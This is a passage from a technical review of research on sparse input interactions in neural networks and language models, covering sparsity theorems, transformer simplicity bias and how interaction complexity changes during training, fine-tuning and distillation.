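Shen and colleagues describe this as "relatively significant" transferability, but these values are hard to judge. They give no similarity figure for unrelated sentences for comparison, and leaving out interactions with unshared words can only raise the result. The values also varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Li and Zhang's 60–80% is not comparable, because they counted interactions, while this measure weights them by strength.

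The decline from 0.565 to 0.416 is easier to interpret. Weaker interactions carry over less well, as Li and Zhang also found when they compared networks. They calculated what share of the salient interactions in network A were also salient in network B, keeping B's threshold at 5% and raising A's from 5% to 30%. The share rose from about 0.5 to as much as 0.95. For one pair of VGG-13 image classifiers, it rose from 0.61 to 0.95. At the usual 5% threshold, about four in ten of the salient interactions in one of these classifiers were not salient in the other, so the number that reliably recurs is smaller than the total number of salient interactions.

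Random sets of the same sizes usually overlapped by less than 0.05. This overlap indicates sparsity because its expected value equals the random set's share of all possible interactions. Fewer than 5% of the possible interactions were therefore usually salient in network B.

Qin and colleagues found that interactions were much less stable in language models when they changed only the formatting of a prompt, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In the cases they examined in detail, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. They called an interaction unstable if its effect changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

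To compare models, they averaged the following quantity over all interactions that were salient with either version of the template:

|*I*₁ − *I*₂| / [ ½ (|*I*₁| + |*I*₂|) ]

Here *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the normalised effects of the same interaction with the two templates. An unchanged interaction scores 0, one that doubles scores 0.67 and one that changes sign scores 2. The averages for the 50 models ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, so even the most stable model's interactions changed a great deal.

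Within the same family, larger models were more stable. In the Qwen2.5 series, the average fell from 1.68 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 for the one with 72 billion. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and answers, made almost all models more stable, as did including a single worked example in the prompt. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input, were generally less stable than ordinary ones.

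The effect of instruction tuning fits the training hypothesis if "clearer" concepts are those that stay the same when the formatting changes. But larger models were also more stable, which the strict version of that hypothesis does not predict. We can't infer from either result how many interactions a model uses, because a long list of interactions can be as stable as a short one.

### Consistent effects, errors and failed cases

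In Li and Zhang's discrimination test, which measures how consistently an interaction pushes the model's score in one direction, the average result was usually above 0.8. Chance alone would give more than the minimum of 0.5, because an interaction that is salient for only one input automatically gets 1, and one with random signs in ten inputs would get about 0.62 on average. Li and Zhang reduced this problem by giving more weight to interactions that were salient more often.

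There is no corresponding figure for OPT-1.3B. Shen and colleagues listed the strongest interactions for a few sentences and judged that most agreed with human understanding. For instance, in a sentence about how brain cells communicate through electrical and chemical signals, "electrical" and "and" together added 4.82 to the score for "chemical". That interaction is reasonable, but a few plausible examples are weaker evidence than a measurement over many inputs.

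They also used interactions to explain two mistakes. OPT-1.3B wrote that Isaac Newton was born in the village of "Newton", and the strongest contribution to this answer, 6.26, came from the word "Newton" in the prompt. The other mistake was in a riddle about Mike's mum, who has three kids, two of them named Luis and Drake. Asked to name the third, the model answered "Drake", and the word "Drake" in the prompt contributed 6.94.

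Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may have made the first mistake because it had not learned from biographies, but the interactions cannot confirm this. They had better evidence for their explanation of the mistake on the riddle, whose text began with a line break. When they removed the line break, an interaction for "Mike" appeared and the model answered correctly. This tests their explanation, but on only one example.

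Li and Zhang also looked for conditions in which networks do not form transferable concepts, including the random labels and noisy inputs mentioned earlier. In the noise experiment, they replaced each input *x* with (1 − δ)*x* + δε, where ε is random noise and δ ranges from 0 to 1. Transfer and consistency fell in both experiments, but they did not report how many interactions were salient. The results show that poor training data can make interactions less meaningful, but not that it makes them more numerous, which the training hypothesis would suggest.

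In the remaining case, networks trained on pictures of blue birds on red backgrounds could use colour as a shortcut. They relied little on interactions between image regions, yet their accuracy was 100%, compared with about 96% for networks trained on the original pictures. A network can therefore rely on simple effects because its task is easy, and high accuracy does not mean that it has learned rich concepts.

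### Much longer inputs

The counts so far require a score for every masked version of an input, which limits them to roughly a dozen variables. They also come from a small group of researchers. Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of both traditional-network studies and the OPT-1.3B study. Wen Shen, first author of the OPT-1.3B study, is the corresponding author of the prompt-formatting study.

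SPEX and ProxySPEX come from a separate group that includes Justin Kang, Landon Butler, Kannan Ramchandran and Bin Yu. SPEX can analyse inputs with about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20. It assumes that only a few terms in the Fourier basis matter. It tries a selected set of masks rather than every mask, then uses a technique from error-correcting codes to work out which terms could have produced the resulting scores.

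In tests on long texts, SPEX reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% better than methods that give each part of the input a single value. Interactions therefore matter in long texts as well as in short sentences. But SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It first fits a set of decision trees to the masked scores, then extracts the interactions from them. It uses the group's observation that in language models, strong interactions among several words usually come with strong interactions among smaller subsets of those words.

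This independently supports the idea that language models use sparse interactions, because a short list of terms would have reconstructed the outputs poorly if the sparsity assumption were badly wrong. But a good reconstruction can still miss complex interactions. The Fourier basis weights all masked versions of a text equally, and about 95% of the versions of a 1,000-word text keep between 469 and 531 words. An AND interaction among ten words is present only when all ten are kept, which happens in one version out of 1,024. Leaving it out would hardly affect the average error, even if it strongly affected the output for the complete text.

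### Shares of the possible interactions

Dividing each count by the number of possible interactions seems to put the studies on a common scale. The table uses each study's own number of variables. For Li and Zhang, this is an assumed nine, which matches their faces, motorbikes and tic-tac-toe boards, although their range of 20 to 80 also covers other inputs.

| Study and input | Variables | How they selected interactions | Number | Share of those possible |
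|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang, small networks | 9 | Above 5% of the strongest effect for that input | 20–80 | 4–16% of AND, or 2–8% of AND and OR |
| Cheng and colleagues, MNIST digits | 10 | Above 5% of the strongest effect in any image | 21.8 | 1.1% of AND and OR |
| Cheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 photographs | 12 | Above 5% of the strongest effect in any image | 45.6 | 0.6% of AND and OR |
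| Qin and colleagues, language models | 13 | Strongest 3% or 5% | 490–820 | 3–5% of AND and OR |

The 50 to 150 interactions that Lou and colleagues reported would be 2% to 7% of the AND and OR interactions possible for ten words, but only 0.6% to 1.8% of those possible for twelve. This share can't be calculated for Shen and colleagues' results because they did not state how many words they masked.

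The two rows for Cheng and colleagues show why the share of possible interactions that are salient is a poor measure of sparsity. The photographs had about twice as many salient interactions as the digits but only half the share, because the researchers masked 12 patches in each photograph and 10 in each digit. Each additional variable doubles the number of possible interactions. A word that has no influence on the model takes part in no salient interactions, so adding it leaves their number unchanged but halves their share. With 1,000 words, there are about 10^301 possible interactions, and even a million salient ones would be a negligible share.

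Raw counts avoid this problem but have others. A longer or more complicated input gives a network more to respond to, and the studies used different masks, scores and selection rules. For their images, Cheng and colleagues counted the effects above a threshold, while Qin and colleagues set the count for their questions as a percentage they chose themselves.

In both groups, a small share of the interactions accounts for most of the effect, but these studies do not show whether language models are more, less or equally sparse compared with traditional networks. The raw numbers alone would suggest that language models use more interactions, while the shares could support either conclusion, depending on which rows are compared.

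An appendix to Li and Zhang's paper comes closest to a direct comparison. It lists strong interactions for a small film-review CNN and OPT-1.3B. For the sentence "It is not too fast and not too slow", the CNN's strongest effects were 6.49 and 4.87, for the two occurrences of "not too". For a sentence about diabetes, OPT-1.3B's strongest effects were 3.10 for "Diabetes" and 3.08 for "body" and "stores" together. But the models were given different sentences and tasks, and Li and Zhang did not count either model's interactions.

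A proper comparison would be fairly easy to run. Cheng and colleagues studied BERT models with ten-word film reviews, each of which requires only 1,024 masked versions. Researchers could give the same reviews to a small CNN and a large language model, using the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" as the score for both. They could then count how many interactions each model needs to keep the error below a fixed fraction of its range of scores, which would make a salience threshold unnecessary. If the numbers differed, finding out why would require models that vary only in size or only in training.

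## Interaction order as complexity, and when few interactions suffice

The size hypothesis is about how complex each concept is. Researchers usually measure this by order, the number of input variables in an interaction. Order is easy to compute, but it only partly matches the everyday meaning of "complex".

### What order measures

Suppose a model recognises the idiom "once in a blue moon" only when all five words are visible. The idiom then has a single AND interaction of order 5, although to a reader it is one item of vocabulary, hardly more complex than "rarely". A model that still recognises the idiom with any one word missing looks more complicated, even though it recognises it more reliably. If recognition adds 1 to the score, the formula gives an effect of 1 to each of the five sets of four words and −4 to the full set, making six interactions instead of one.

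The order also depends on how researchers divide the text. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, allow a whole phrase to count as one variable, which would give the same idiom an order of 1.

Negation can have a large effect through a low-order interaction. Suppose "good" adds 2 to the score for a favourable review, "not" alone adds 0, and "not good" adds −2. The order-2 interaction between the words is then −2 − 2 − 0 = −4, which is twice as strong as the effect of "good" and in the opposite direction. If "not" reverses the effect of a longer clause, each interaction *S* in the clause produces a second interaction, between "not" and the words in *S*, with an effect of −2*I*(*S*). Adding "not" therefore doubles the number of interactions and raises the highest order by one.

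An interaction's order also doesn't measure how abstract a concept is. The word "justice" can affect a score on its own, which is an order-1 interaction, while an interaction among nine parts of a face has order 9 and involves nothing abstract.

Order also doesn't measure how hard something is to compute. A single artificial neuron can detect whether 100 words are all present, an interaction of order 100, by adding one for each word present and checking whether the total exceeds 99.5. Multiplying two long numbers takes many steps, but if each number is one variable, the order is at most 2. Different measures of computation can also rank programs differently. *ALTA* (2024), which uses small symbolic programs to analyse transformers (the architecture of nearly all current language models), compares two programs for the same task. One has 7 rules, and the other has 31 but needs fewer layers.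 The trained transformers behaved more like the program with 31 rules.

Order does help predict whether a pattern carries over to new data. Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset and checked which salient interactions appeared in both with the same sign. Shared interactions made up over 70% of the effect at order 1 but about 33% at order 6. Some decline would occur anyway, because noise grows with order and because ten variables form 210 sets of six, which makes chance agreement less likely.

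### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that networks use few interactions under common conditions. (Qihan Ren led this work, while Jie Ren led the 2021 study of traditional networks.) Let *n* be the number of words that researchers may mask, and let *ū*(*m*) be the average score over all versions of the input with exactly *m* of them unmasked. Scores count from the fully masked input, so *ū*(0) = 0. The theorem has three premises:

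1. Order limit: *I*(*S*) = 0 for every set of more than *M* words, where *M* is smaller than *n*.
2. Monotonicity: *ū*(*m*) never falls as *m* increases. Individual words may still lower the score.
3. Gradual decline: *ū*(*m*′) ≥ (*m*′/*m*)<sup>*p*</sup> *ū*(*m*) whenever *m*′ ≤ *m*, for some positive constant *p*.

The constant *p* limits how far the average score can fall when words are masked. With half of the words masked, the average score is at least 50% of the full score if *p* is 1, 35% if *p* is 1.5, and 0.1% if *p* is 10.

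Now let *R*<sub>*k*</sub> be the number of interactions of order *k* with a strength of at least τ. The theorem states that

*R*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ [*ū*(1) / (τ |η<sub>*k*</sub>|)] · |λ<sub>*k*</sub> *n*<sup>*p*+δ</sup> + *a*<sub>*k*,⌊*p*⌋−1</sub> *n*<sup>⌊*p*⌋−1</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*k*,0</sub>|

Here ⌊*p*⌋ is *p* rounded down, λ<sub>*k*</sub> lies between −1 and 1, and each coefficient *a* is smaller than *n* in absolute value. The quantity η<sub>*k*</sub> is the sum of all effects of order *k* divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is near zero when positive and negative effects cancel. The term δ corrects the exponent. If it is small and cancellation is limited, the number of salient interactions grows roughly like *n*<sup>*p*</sup>, much more slowly than the number of possible interactions.

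The proof starts from the fact that the interactions add up to every masked score. A set of *k* words is fully visible in a share C(*m*,*k*)/C(*n*,*k*) of the versions that keep *m* words, where C(*m*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. With ten words, five of them visible, this share is 10/45 for a pair. If *A*<sub>*k*</sub> is the sum of all interactions of order *k*, then

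*ū*(*m*) = Σ [C(*m*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)] *A*<sub>*k*</sub>, summed over *k* from 1 to *M*, for every *m* from *M* to *n*

These averages are at least 0 by monotonicity and at most *m*<sup>*p*</sup> *ū*(1) by gradual decline. The order limit leaves only *M* unknown sums. Ren and colleagues write each sum in powers of *n* and use the bounds on the averages to restrict the exponent. Dividing |*A*<sub>*k*</sub>| by |η<sub>*k*</sub>| then gives the total strength at order *k*. If each salient interaction has a strength of at least τ, their number is at most that total divided by τ.

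This last step is true of any function, and η<sub>*k*</sub> has to come from the interactions, so the bound cannot predict how many interactions a model has before someone has extracted them. The correction δ is another weakness, because the upper limit the theorem gives it can become very large when the effects of different orders offset each other.

An OR relation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are ten words and the score is 1 if at least one of the first nine is unmasked, and 0 otherwise. The tenth word has no effect, so there is no interaction of order 10, and the order limit holds with *M* = 9. The average score is 0 with every word masked, 0.9 with one unmasked and 1 with two or more unmasked, so monotonicity and gradual decline with *p* = 1 both hold. Yet there are 511 AND interactions, all equally strong. The theorem still holds because δ raises the exponent from 1 to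 about 2.1, but it no longer guarantees a short list of interactions.

### Parameter count and the theorem

Neither the premises nor the bound include the number of parameters. The same formula applies to a small perceptron and to a language model with billions of parameters, so a larger network need not have more interactions. But the size hypothesis is about the order of interactions, and the theorem assumes a limit on order instead of deriving one. Ren and colleagues' experiments used ten words and *M* = 9, which rules out only the one interaction among all ten words. A large model could satisfy this limit and still rely on interactions of order 8.

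The theorem also allows size to affect the number of interactions indirectly, since a larger model may have a different *p* or more cancellation.

Ren and colleagues think interactions become sparse when a task requires a network to work smoothly on partly hidden inputs, whatever its architecture. The task would then be a third explanation for sparsity, besides size and training, although they assume that the network is well trained.

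### Cases that break the premises

With parity, the average score alternates between 0 and 1 as more of the input becomes visible, which violates monotonicity. Ren and colleagues trained a three-layer perceptron to judge whether the number of ones in a ten-digit binary sequence was odd or even. It classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, and *p* was between 9.9 and 19.7. A periodic function such as the sine of the sum of the inputs also violates monotonicity. Random noise in the output and an OR over all ten words violate the order limit because they create AND interactions at every order.

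There can be few interactions even when a premise is violated. If "once in a blue moon" has no effect until all five words are visible, *ū*(4) is 0 and *ū*(5) is positive, so no value of *p* satisfies gradual decline, even though there is only one interaction. The premises cover only some of the cases in which interactions are sparse, and they exclude some that are even sparser.

Arithmetic could break any of the three conditions. Take "3 + 4 + 2 =", where the correct next token is "9". If masking the 2 makes the model confident that the answer is 7, the score for "9" may fall below its fully masked level, which works against monotonicity. If the model can only guess until every number is visible, gradual decline fails. In that case, the order limit also fails if all the variables are numbers to be added.

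Long chains of conditions are similar. A reader can infer C from A only if both "if A then B" and "if B then C" are present, so the order of the interaction grows with the length of the chain. A model that reasons well over such chains might have few interactions but very complex ones. This possibility matters for the size hypothesis, and ordinary prose is a poor way to test it.

### Evidence from language models

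Ren and colleagues tested the premises on three language models with passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. They used the first 1,000 sentences, with ten words to mask in each and the usual 5% threshold for salience.

| Model | Sentences that satisfied monotonicity | Average number of salient AND interactions in these sentences | Average number in the other sentences |
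|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29.1 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.7 | 79.7 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.2 | 65.9 |

Sentences that violated monotonicity had 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient interactions as those that satisfied it, so the premise is related to sparsity. Even these sentences had less than 8% of the 1,024 possible AND interactions, and the theorem does not explain why. The average bounds for the three models were 198, 293 and 184, about six to seven times the actual numbers of salient interactions.

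The selection of sentences probably made monotonicity look more common than it is. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences in which the full input raised the score by less than a threshold (1 for OPT-1.3B, 2 for LLaMA-7B and 3 for Aquila-7B). Monotonicity must fail when the full input lowers the score, so this rule removed the clearest failures.

They found values of *p* around 0.9 to 1.5, which supports gradual decline. But each input had at least 30 words, so they never masked more than a third of it. Scores might fall faster if more of the text were missing.

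The evidence for the order limit is less direct. High-order interactions were close to zero in all three models, but Ren and colleagues tested this with both AND and OR interactions, while the theorem covers only AND interactions. An OR relation expressed only through AND interactions would produce many high-order terms. Ren and colleagues also let the fitted scores differ from the real ones by up to 4% of the gap between the scores for the full and fully masked inputs.

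The same experiments include a traditional network, a five-layer perceptron trained on tabular data about television news. It had 54.4 salient interactions on average, more than any of the language models, even though its threshold was stricter, at 10% of the strongest effect. The training hypothesis would predict this direction. But table rows and selected Wikipedia sentences are very different inputs, and LLaMA-7B came close with 50.5. The numbers also varied a lot between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 52 for OPT-1.3B against an average of only 29.

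Zhang and colleagues later replaced the order limit and gradual decline with a smoothness condition and allowed OR interactions. If the full score is scaled to about 1, the condition is

|*ū*(*m*+2) − 2*ū*(*m*+1) + *ū*(*m*)| ≤ *C*/*n*

which means that the average benefit of unmasking one more word cannot change abruptly. Their new bound on the number of salient interactions is

*U* = *W* / (ηε)

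where ε is both the permitted error and the threshold for salience. *W* is the smallest total of the net effects at each order, AND and OR separately, that can match the average scores within that error. The factor η again measures cancellation. It averaged 0.376 in the language models and 0.247 in the CNNs, so effects of opposite sign cancelled more in the CNNs.

With a full score of 1 and an ε of 0.02, *W* must be at least 0.98, because the effects have to add up to almost the full score. At the average values of η, the bound is therefore at least about 130 for the language models and 198 for the CNNs. The average numbers Zhang and colleagues found ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models. They generated 10,000 random sequences of average scores for each setting and reported the value of *W* that 95% of them stayed below, so they did not prove a limit on *W* for every model that meets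 the conditions.

Parameter count does not appear in this version either. Zhang and colleagues examined whether sparsity depends on model size and found it relatively stable across sizes, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This is evidence against a strong link between size and the number of interactions, but it does not show whether the order of those interactions changes with size.

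### The preference of transformers for insensitive functions

Other researchers study which functions transformers tend to compute, without extracting interactions. The functions they consider take a string of zeros and ones and return yes or no. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of positions where flipping the digit changes the output, and average sensitivity is the mean over all possible inputs. If 1 stands for an unmasked word and 0 for a masked one, a flip masks or unmasks one word.

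If a function's two outputs are +1 and −1, its average sensitivity equals the average order of its Fourier terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. Ranking functions by average sensitivity can give a very different result from ranking them by the order of their AND interactions.

| The output is "yes" when | Highest AND order | AND interactions | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| one particular word is unmasked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
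| five particular words are all unmasked | 5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| at least one of the five is unmasked | 5 | 31 | 0.31 |
| an odd number of the five is unmasked | 5 | 31 | 5 |

A five-word AND has low sensitivity because adding or removing one word usually doesn't change its output when several of the words are missing. A preference for insensitive functions therefore disfavors parity but not long idioms or other high-order AND patterns.

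Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a traditional type of deep network, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. They first measured networks with random, untrained parameters, mostly on strings of 20 digits. When they drew the parameters uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With the starting values used in practice, both had low sensitivity, but transformers' was still somewhat lower.

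They then trained both on 1,000 random strings of 40 digits with random labels. Many functions fit such data perfectly, so the one a network learns shows which kind it tends to learn. Once both networks fitted the training data, the transformers had much lower sensitivity. In another test, the correct label depended on only a few of the digits and 10% of the training labels were wrong. Transformers generalised almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the errors and did poorly on new strings.

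In the experiment with random labels, the transformers and LSTMs had similar numbers of parameters and the same training data. The difference between them therefore suggests an effect of architecture, a factor that neither the size hypothesis nor the training hypothesis includes. If language models turn out to have simpler interactions than LSTMs, part of the reason could be that they are transformers.

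Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) extend work by Hahn and Rofin (2024) to explain where the preference comes from in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. A transformer combines information from different positions by averaging, so changing one of *N* digits normally changes the result by an amount proportional to 1/*N*. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations by their spread, can magnify this change if the spread is close to zero. But only a tiny region of the parameter space produces such a small spread, and random starting values almost always fall outside it.

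Their theorem covers transformers of width *D* (the length of the list of numbers that represents each position) with *L* layers. For almost every parameter setting and all sufficiently long inputs, at least

*N*<sup>(*D*−1)/(2*L*) − 5</sup>

strings have a sensitivity of zero, so no single flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, and a random transformer will therefore fail to compute it once the inputs are long enough. The majority function, which reports whether there are more ones than zeros, has exponentially many, so the theorem does not exclude it. Transformers learned it reliably in the experiments.

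Model size enters this formula, but width and depth have opposite effects. With a width of 768 and 12 layers, the exponent is about 27. Doubling the width raises it to about 59, while doubling the number of layers lowers it to about 11, even though both changes add parameters. The guarantee also has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. For strings of 100 digits, 100<sup>27</sup> is larger than the total number of strings, so the guarantee cannot apply at that length. The theorem even excludes a function that copies the first digit, though Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it easily at moderate lengths.

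A preference for simple functions is not always an advantage. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers can settle on a function simpler than the true one when the input features contain noise. In some of its other experiments, transformers and LSTMs both came close to the best possible accuracy, with no clear difference in sensitivity.

Applying these results to language models also means extending them from digits to words. A language model first converts each word into a learned list of numbers, and Teney and Jiang suggest that this conversion can be arbitrarily complex even if the later layers favour simple functions. A model could then prefer simple combinations of words and still have complicated knowledge about each word, which interaction order does not measure.

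## How training changes the complexity of interactions

Training can move a transformer far from any initial preference for simple functions. The training hypothesis requires training to remove accidental interactions faster than it adds genuine ones, so the natural test is to extract a network's interactions repeatedly as it trains. In small networks tested this way, training first made interactions simpler and later made them more complex.

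### Two phases of learning

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) followed small networks through 512 passes over their training data. LeNet, AlexNet and three VGG networks classified images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. BERT-Tiny and BERT-Medium classified film reviews from SST-2, and DGCNN classified three-dimensional shapes from ShapeNet. Each input had ten variables: tokens for the reviews, clusters of points for the shapes, and patches of the network's early internal features for the images.

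Before training, when the parameters are random, most of the interaction strength lies at medium orders. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions weaken and low-order ones strengthen, until most networks rely almost entirely on the simplest interactions. In the second phase, the networks gradually learn higher-order interactions. Around the same time, a gap opens between test loss and training loss (the error on each set of data). A growing gap is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training examples. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* reports the same two phases for largely the same networks and datasets.

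The bulge at medium orders arises mostly because there are more possible sets of variables at those orders. Ten variables form 10 sets of one, 252 sets of five and 10 sets of nine. Zhang and colleagues show that if all interactions are random numbers of the same typical size, the expected total strength at each order is proportional to the number of sets. An untrained network can therefore appear to favour medium orders even if no single interaction among five variables is especially strong.

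Some early interactions may also seem to be removed in the first phase only because they have become negligible compared with the new ones. *Towards the Dynamics* counts an interaction as salient if its effect is at least 3% of the average gap between the scores for the full and fully masked inputs. This gap usually grows a lot as a network becomes more confident, so an interaction can stop being salient even if its effect has not changed. For example, an effect of 0.01 is salient when the gap is 0.1 but not when it is 10.

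Zhang and colleagues set the boundary between the phases at the point where the loss gap began to grow, so the timing of the second phase is not fully independent evidence either. They did observe that most networks had their simplest interactions just before that point. Test accuracy also kept rising in the second phase, so either some of the newly learned complex interactions were useful or the simple ones were still improving.

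### Why simple interactions come first

*Towards the Dynamics* explains the second phase with a model of noisy learning. It takes the interactions of the fully trained network as the target and solves for the effects that would fit this target best if the network detected each interaction unreliably.

Let *w*<sub>*T*</sub> be the effect of a set *T* of variables at some point during training, and *w*\*<sub>*T*</sub> its final effect. Each interaction has a trigger that is 1 when all variables in *T* are unmasked and 0 otherwise. The proof adds independent noise to every trigger, with variance 2<sup>|*T*|</sup>σ², because noise in a network's scores grows with order in this way. Averaging over the noise gives the quantity to minimise:

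(mean squared error over all masked inputs) + σ² Σ 2<sup>|*T*|</sup> *w*<sub>*T*</sub>²

The second term is a penalty that doubles with each additional variable. The best solution is

*ŵ* = (*J*ᵀ*J* + 2<sup>*n*</sup> diag(*c*))<sup>−1</sup> *J*ᵀ*J* *w*\*

where *J* is the table of triggers for all masked inputs and *c* lists the noise variances. When σ² is 0, *ŵ* equals the final effects.

Suppose a network ends up with three effects of strength 1, one for each of two words and one for the pair. The formula gives the following values at different noise levels.

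| Noise σ² | Effect of each word | Effect of the pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 0.025 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the effects grow as the noise falls, but the pair's effect lags behind those of the single words. If training gradually reduces the noise, complex interactions will therefore appear later than simple ones. *Towards the Dynamics* checks numerically, for several numbers of variables, that the advantage of lower-order interactions shrinks as σ² falls. It explains the first phase less formally, as the move from random initial interactions to the solution for a large σ².

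The predicted distributions over orders closely matched those of real networks. However, the comparison used each network's own final interactions as *w*\* and the best-fitting value of σ² at each point in training. Adjusting σ² alone can therefore reproduce the sequence of distributions, but the model does not predict when the changes will happen or how complex the final interactions will be. Under this model, a network whose final interactions were all simple would never acquire complex ones. The formula does not include parameter count, so the model does not directly support the size hypothesis.

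### Order and generalisation

If high-order interactions mostly reflect overfitting, they should carry over poorly from training data to test data. Zhang and colleagues averaged each interaction over the training images in a category, did the same for the test images, and compared the two sets of averages. The similarity fell as the order rose in all four cases they tested: LeNet on MNIST, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and VGG-13 on bird photographs and Tiny-ImageNet.

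They also gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training images, about 100 of the 60,000 in MNIST. The networks used much higher-order interactions to classify these images than correctly labelled ones. This makes sense, because the simple patterns in a picture of a three all point to "three". To learn the label "seven" for that picture, a network needs a combination of details that hardly any other picture has.

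*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how interaction strength was distributed across all orders in VGG-11, VGG-16, AlexNet and BERT-Medium. While the loss gap was still close to zero, the networks developed a decaying distribution, with most strength at order 1 and less at each higher order. During overfitting, the change from that distribution was spindle-shaped, largest at the medium orders and small at the lowest and highest orders.

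To test whether patterns that don't generalise produce this shape, Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of well-trained networks, or slightly altered the input images to mislead the networks. Both changes produced spindle-shaped distributions of new interactions, and stronger changes produced larger distributions.

These tests show that noise tends to produce a spindle, as one would expect from the number of sets at each order, but they don't show that everything in a spindle is noise. Cheng and colleagues say that their theory describes a general trend and cannot classify individual interactions. They also measured change during overfitting as the absolute difference between the later and earlier distributions, which is a problem because a loss of strength at some order would count as newly emerged strength.

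Their method for separating the two kinds of interaction has a similar limit. It fits the observed distribution with the sum of a decaying curve and a spindle. The spindle's strength at order *m* is proportional to the number of ways to choose *m* items from α*n*, where α accounts for the variables that don't interact in a trained network. With ten variables (*n* = 10) and an α of 0.6, the spindle would peak at order 3. The method could then attribute much of the strength of three-word patterns to noise, even though many ordinary phrases have three words.

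### "More training" and "better training"

The training hypothesis implies lower-order interactions only if accidental patterns tend to involve many variables. This seems to be true on average in small networks. But training has two phases, so extra passes make interactions simpler at first and more complex later.

The effect of "better training" is harder to predict because it depends on what the phrase means. Stopping before the loss gap opens, or using enough data to delay the gap, should produce simpler interactions. Training to the highest test accuracy would continue into the second phase, because accuracy was still rising there, and may therefore produce more complex interactions than stopping earlier.

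The number of passes over the training data also affects any comparison with language models. Zhang and colleagues' small networks were trained on their data 512 times, while a language model is usually trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. If repetition causes the second phase, language models could have simpler interactions than traditional networks just because their training repeats data less. That would still be an effect of training, but it would result from the amount of data available rather than from more careful training.

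### Fine-tuning language models

The same group has since tracked interactions in language models during fine-tuning on prompts paired with the desired answers. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that had already been instruction-tuned.

| Dataset | Models |
|---|---|
| GoEmotions, about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B |
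| Unilaw-R1-Data, legal questions | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B |
| Databricks-Dolly-15k, instructions and answers | Gemma-3 4B |

They compared the interactions at each point with those before fine-tuning, and sorted them into removed, preserved and newly emerged ones. For each group, they measured the share of its strength that belongs to interactions that also occur, with the same sign, in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. They also measured the share of strength that remains after positive and negative effects cancel, like η in the sparsity theorem. For example, effects of 3 and −2 have a total strength of 5 but sum to 1, so 20% remains.

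Most of the removal happened within about the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions were mainly high-order, their effects nearly cancelled out, and almost none occurred in the second model. The preserved interactions were mainly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their strength was shared with the second model. Few new interactions emerged in this early stage, and those that did were relatively reliable. Many more emerged later, mostly high-order interactions that cancelled each other and rarely occurred in the second model. As they emerged, the gap between training and test loss grew.

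The preserved interactions also predicted the answers better on their own than the removed or late-emerging ones. This test is fairly easy to pass, since groups of effects that cancel out can't contribute much to a prediction.

In the early stage, training removed complex, unreliable interactions from a language model of fixed size, which is some of the best evidence for the mechanism behind the training hypothesis. The later stage shows why the length of training matters. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps on GoEmotions cover 64,000 examples, or roughly one pass through the dataset, and training continued for 30 passes. On this dataset, almost all of the harmful stage therefore used comments the model had already seen. The study did not include an equally long run on fresh examples, which would show whether repetition caused the harm.

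Some of the apparent change may also come from the definitions. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays salient at every point checked. If it falls below the threshold once and then returns, it counts as newly emerged. This matters because repeating the search for AND and OR interactions on the same model can give quite different results. The test for sharing is also biased because the second model has been fine-tuned too. An interaction that both models had at first and then lost would look as though it did not generalise.

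The study used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It is uncertain whether pretraining, which trains all the weights from a random start, goes through the same stages.

### Distilling a large model into a smaller one

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Researchers can use it to test the training hypothesis by comparing a student before and after distillation, or by comparing a distilled student with a copy trained on the same dataset without a teacher. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, July 2026) made these comparisons for seven students and six distillation methods. All training used the Dolly dataset, and up to 13 words of each instruction served as variables.

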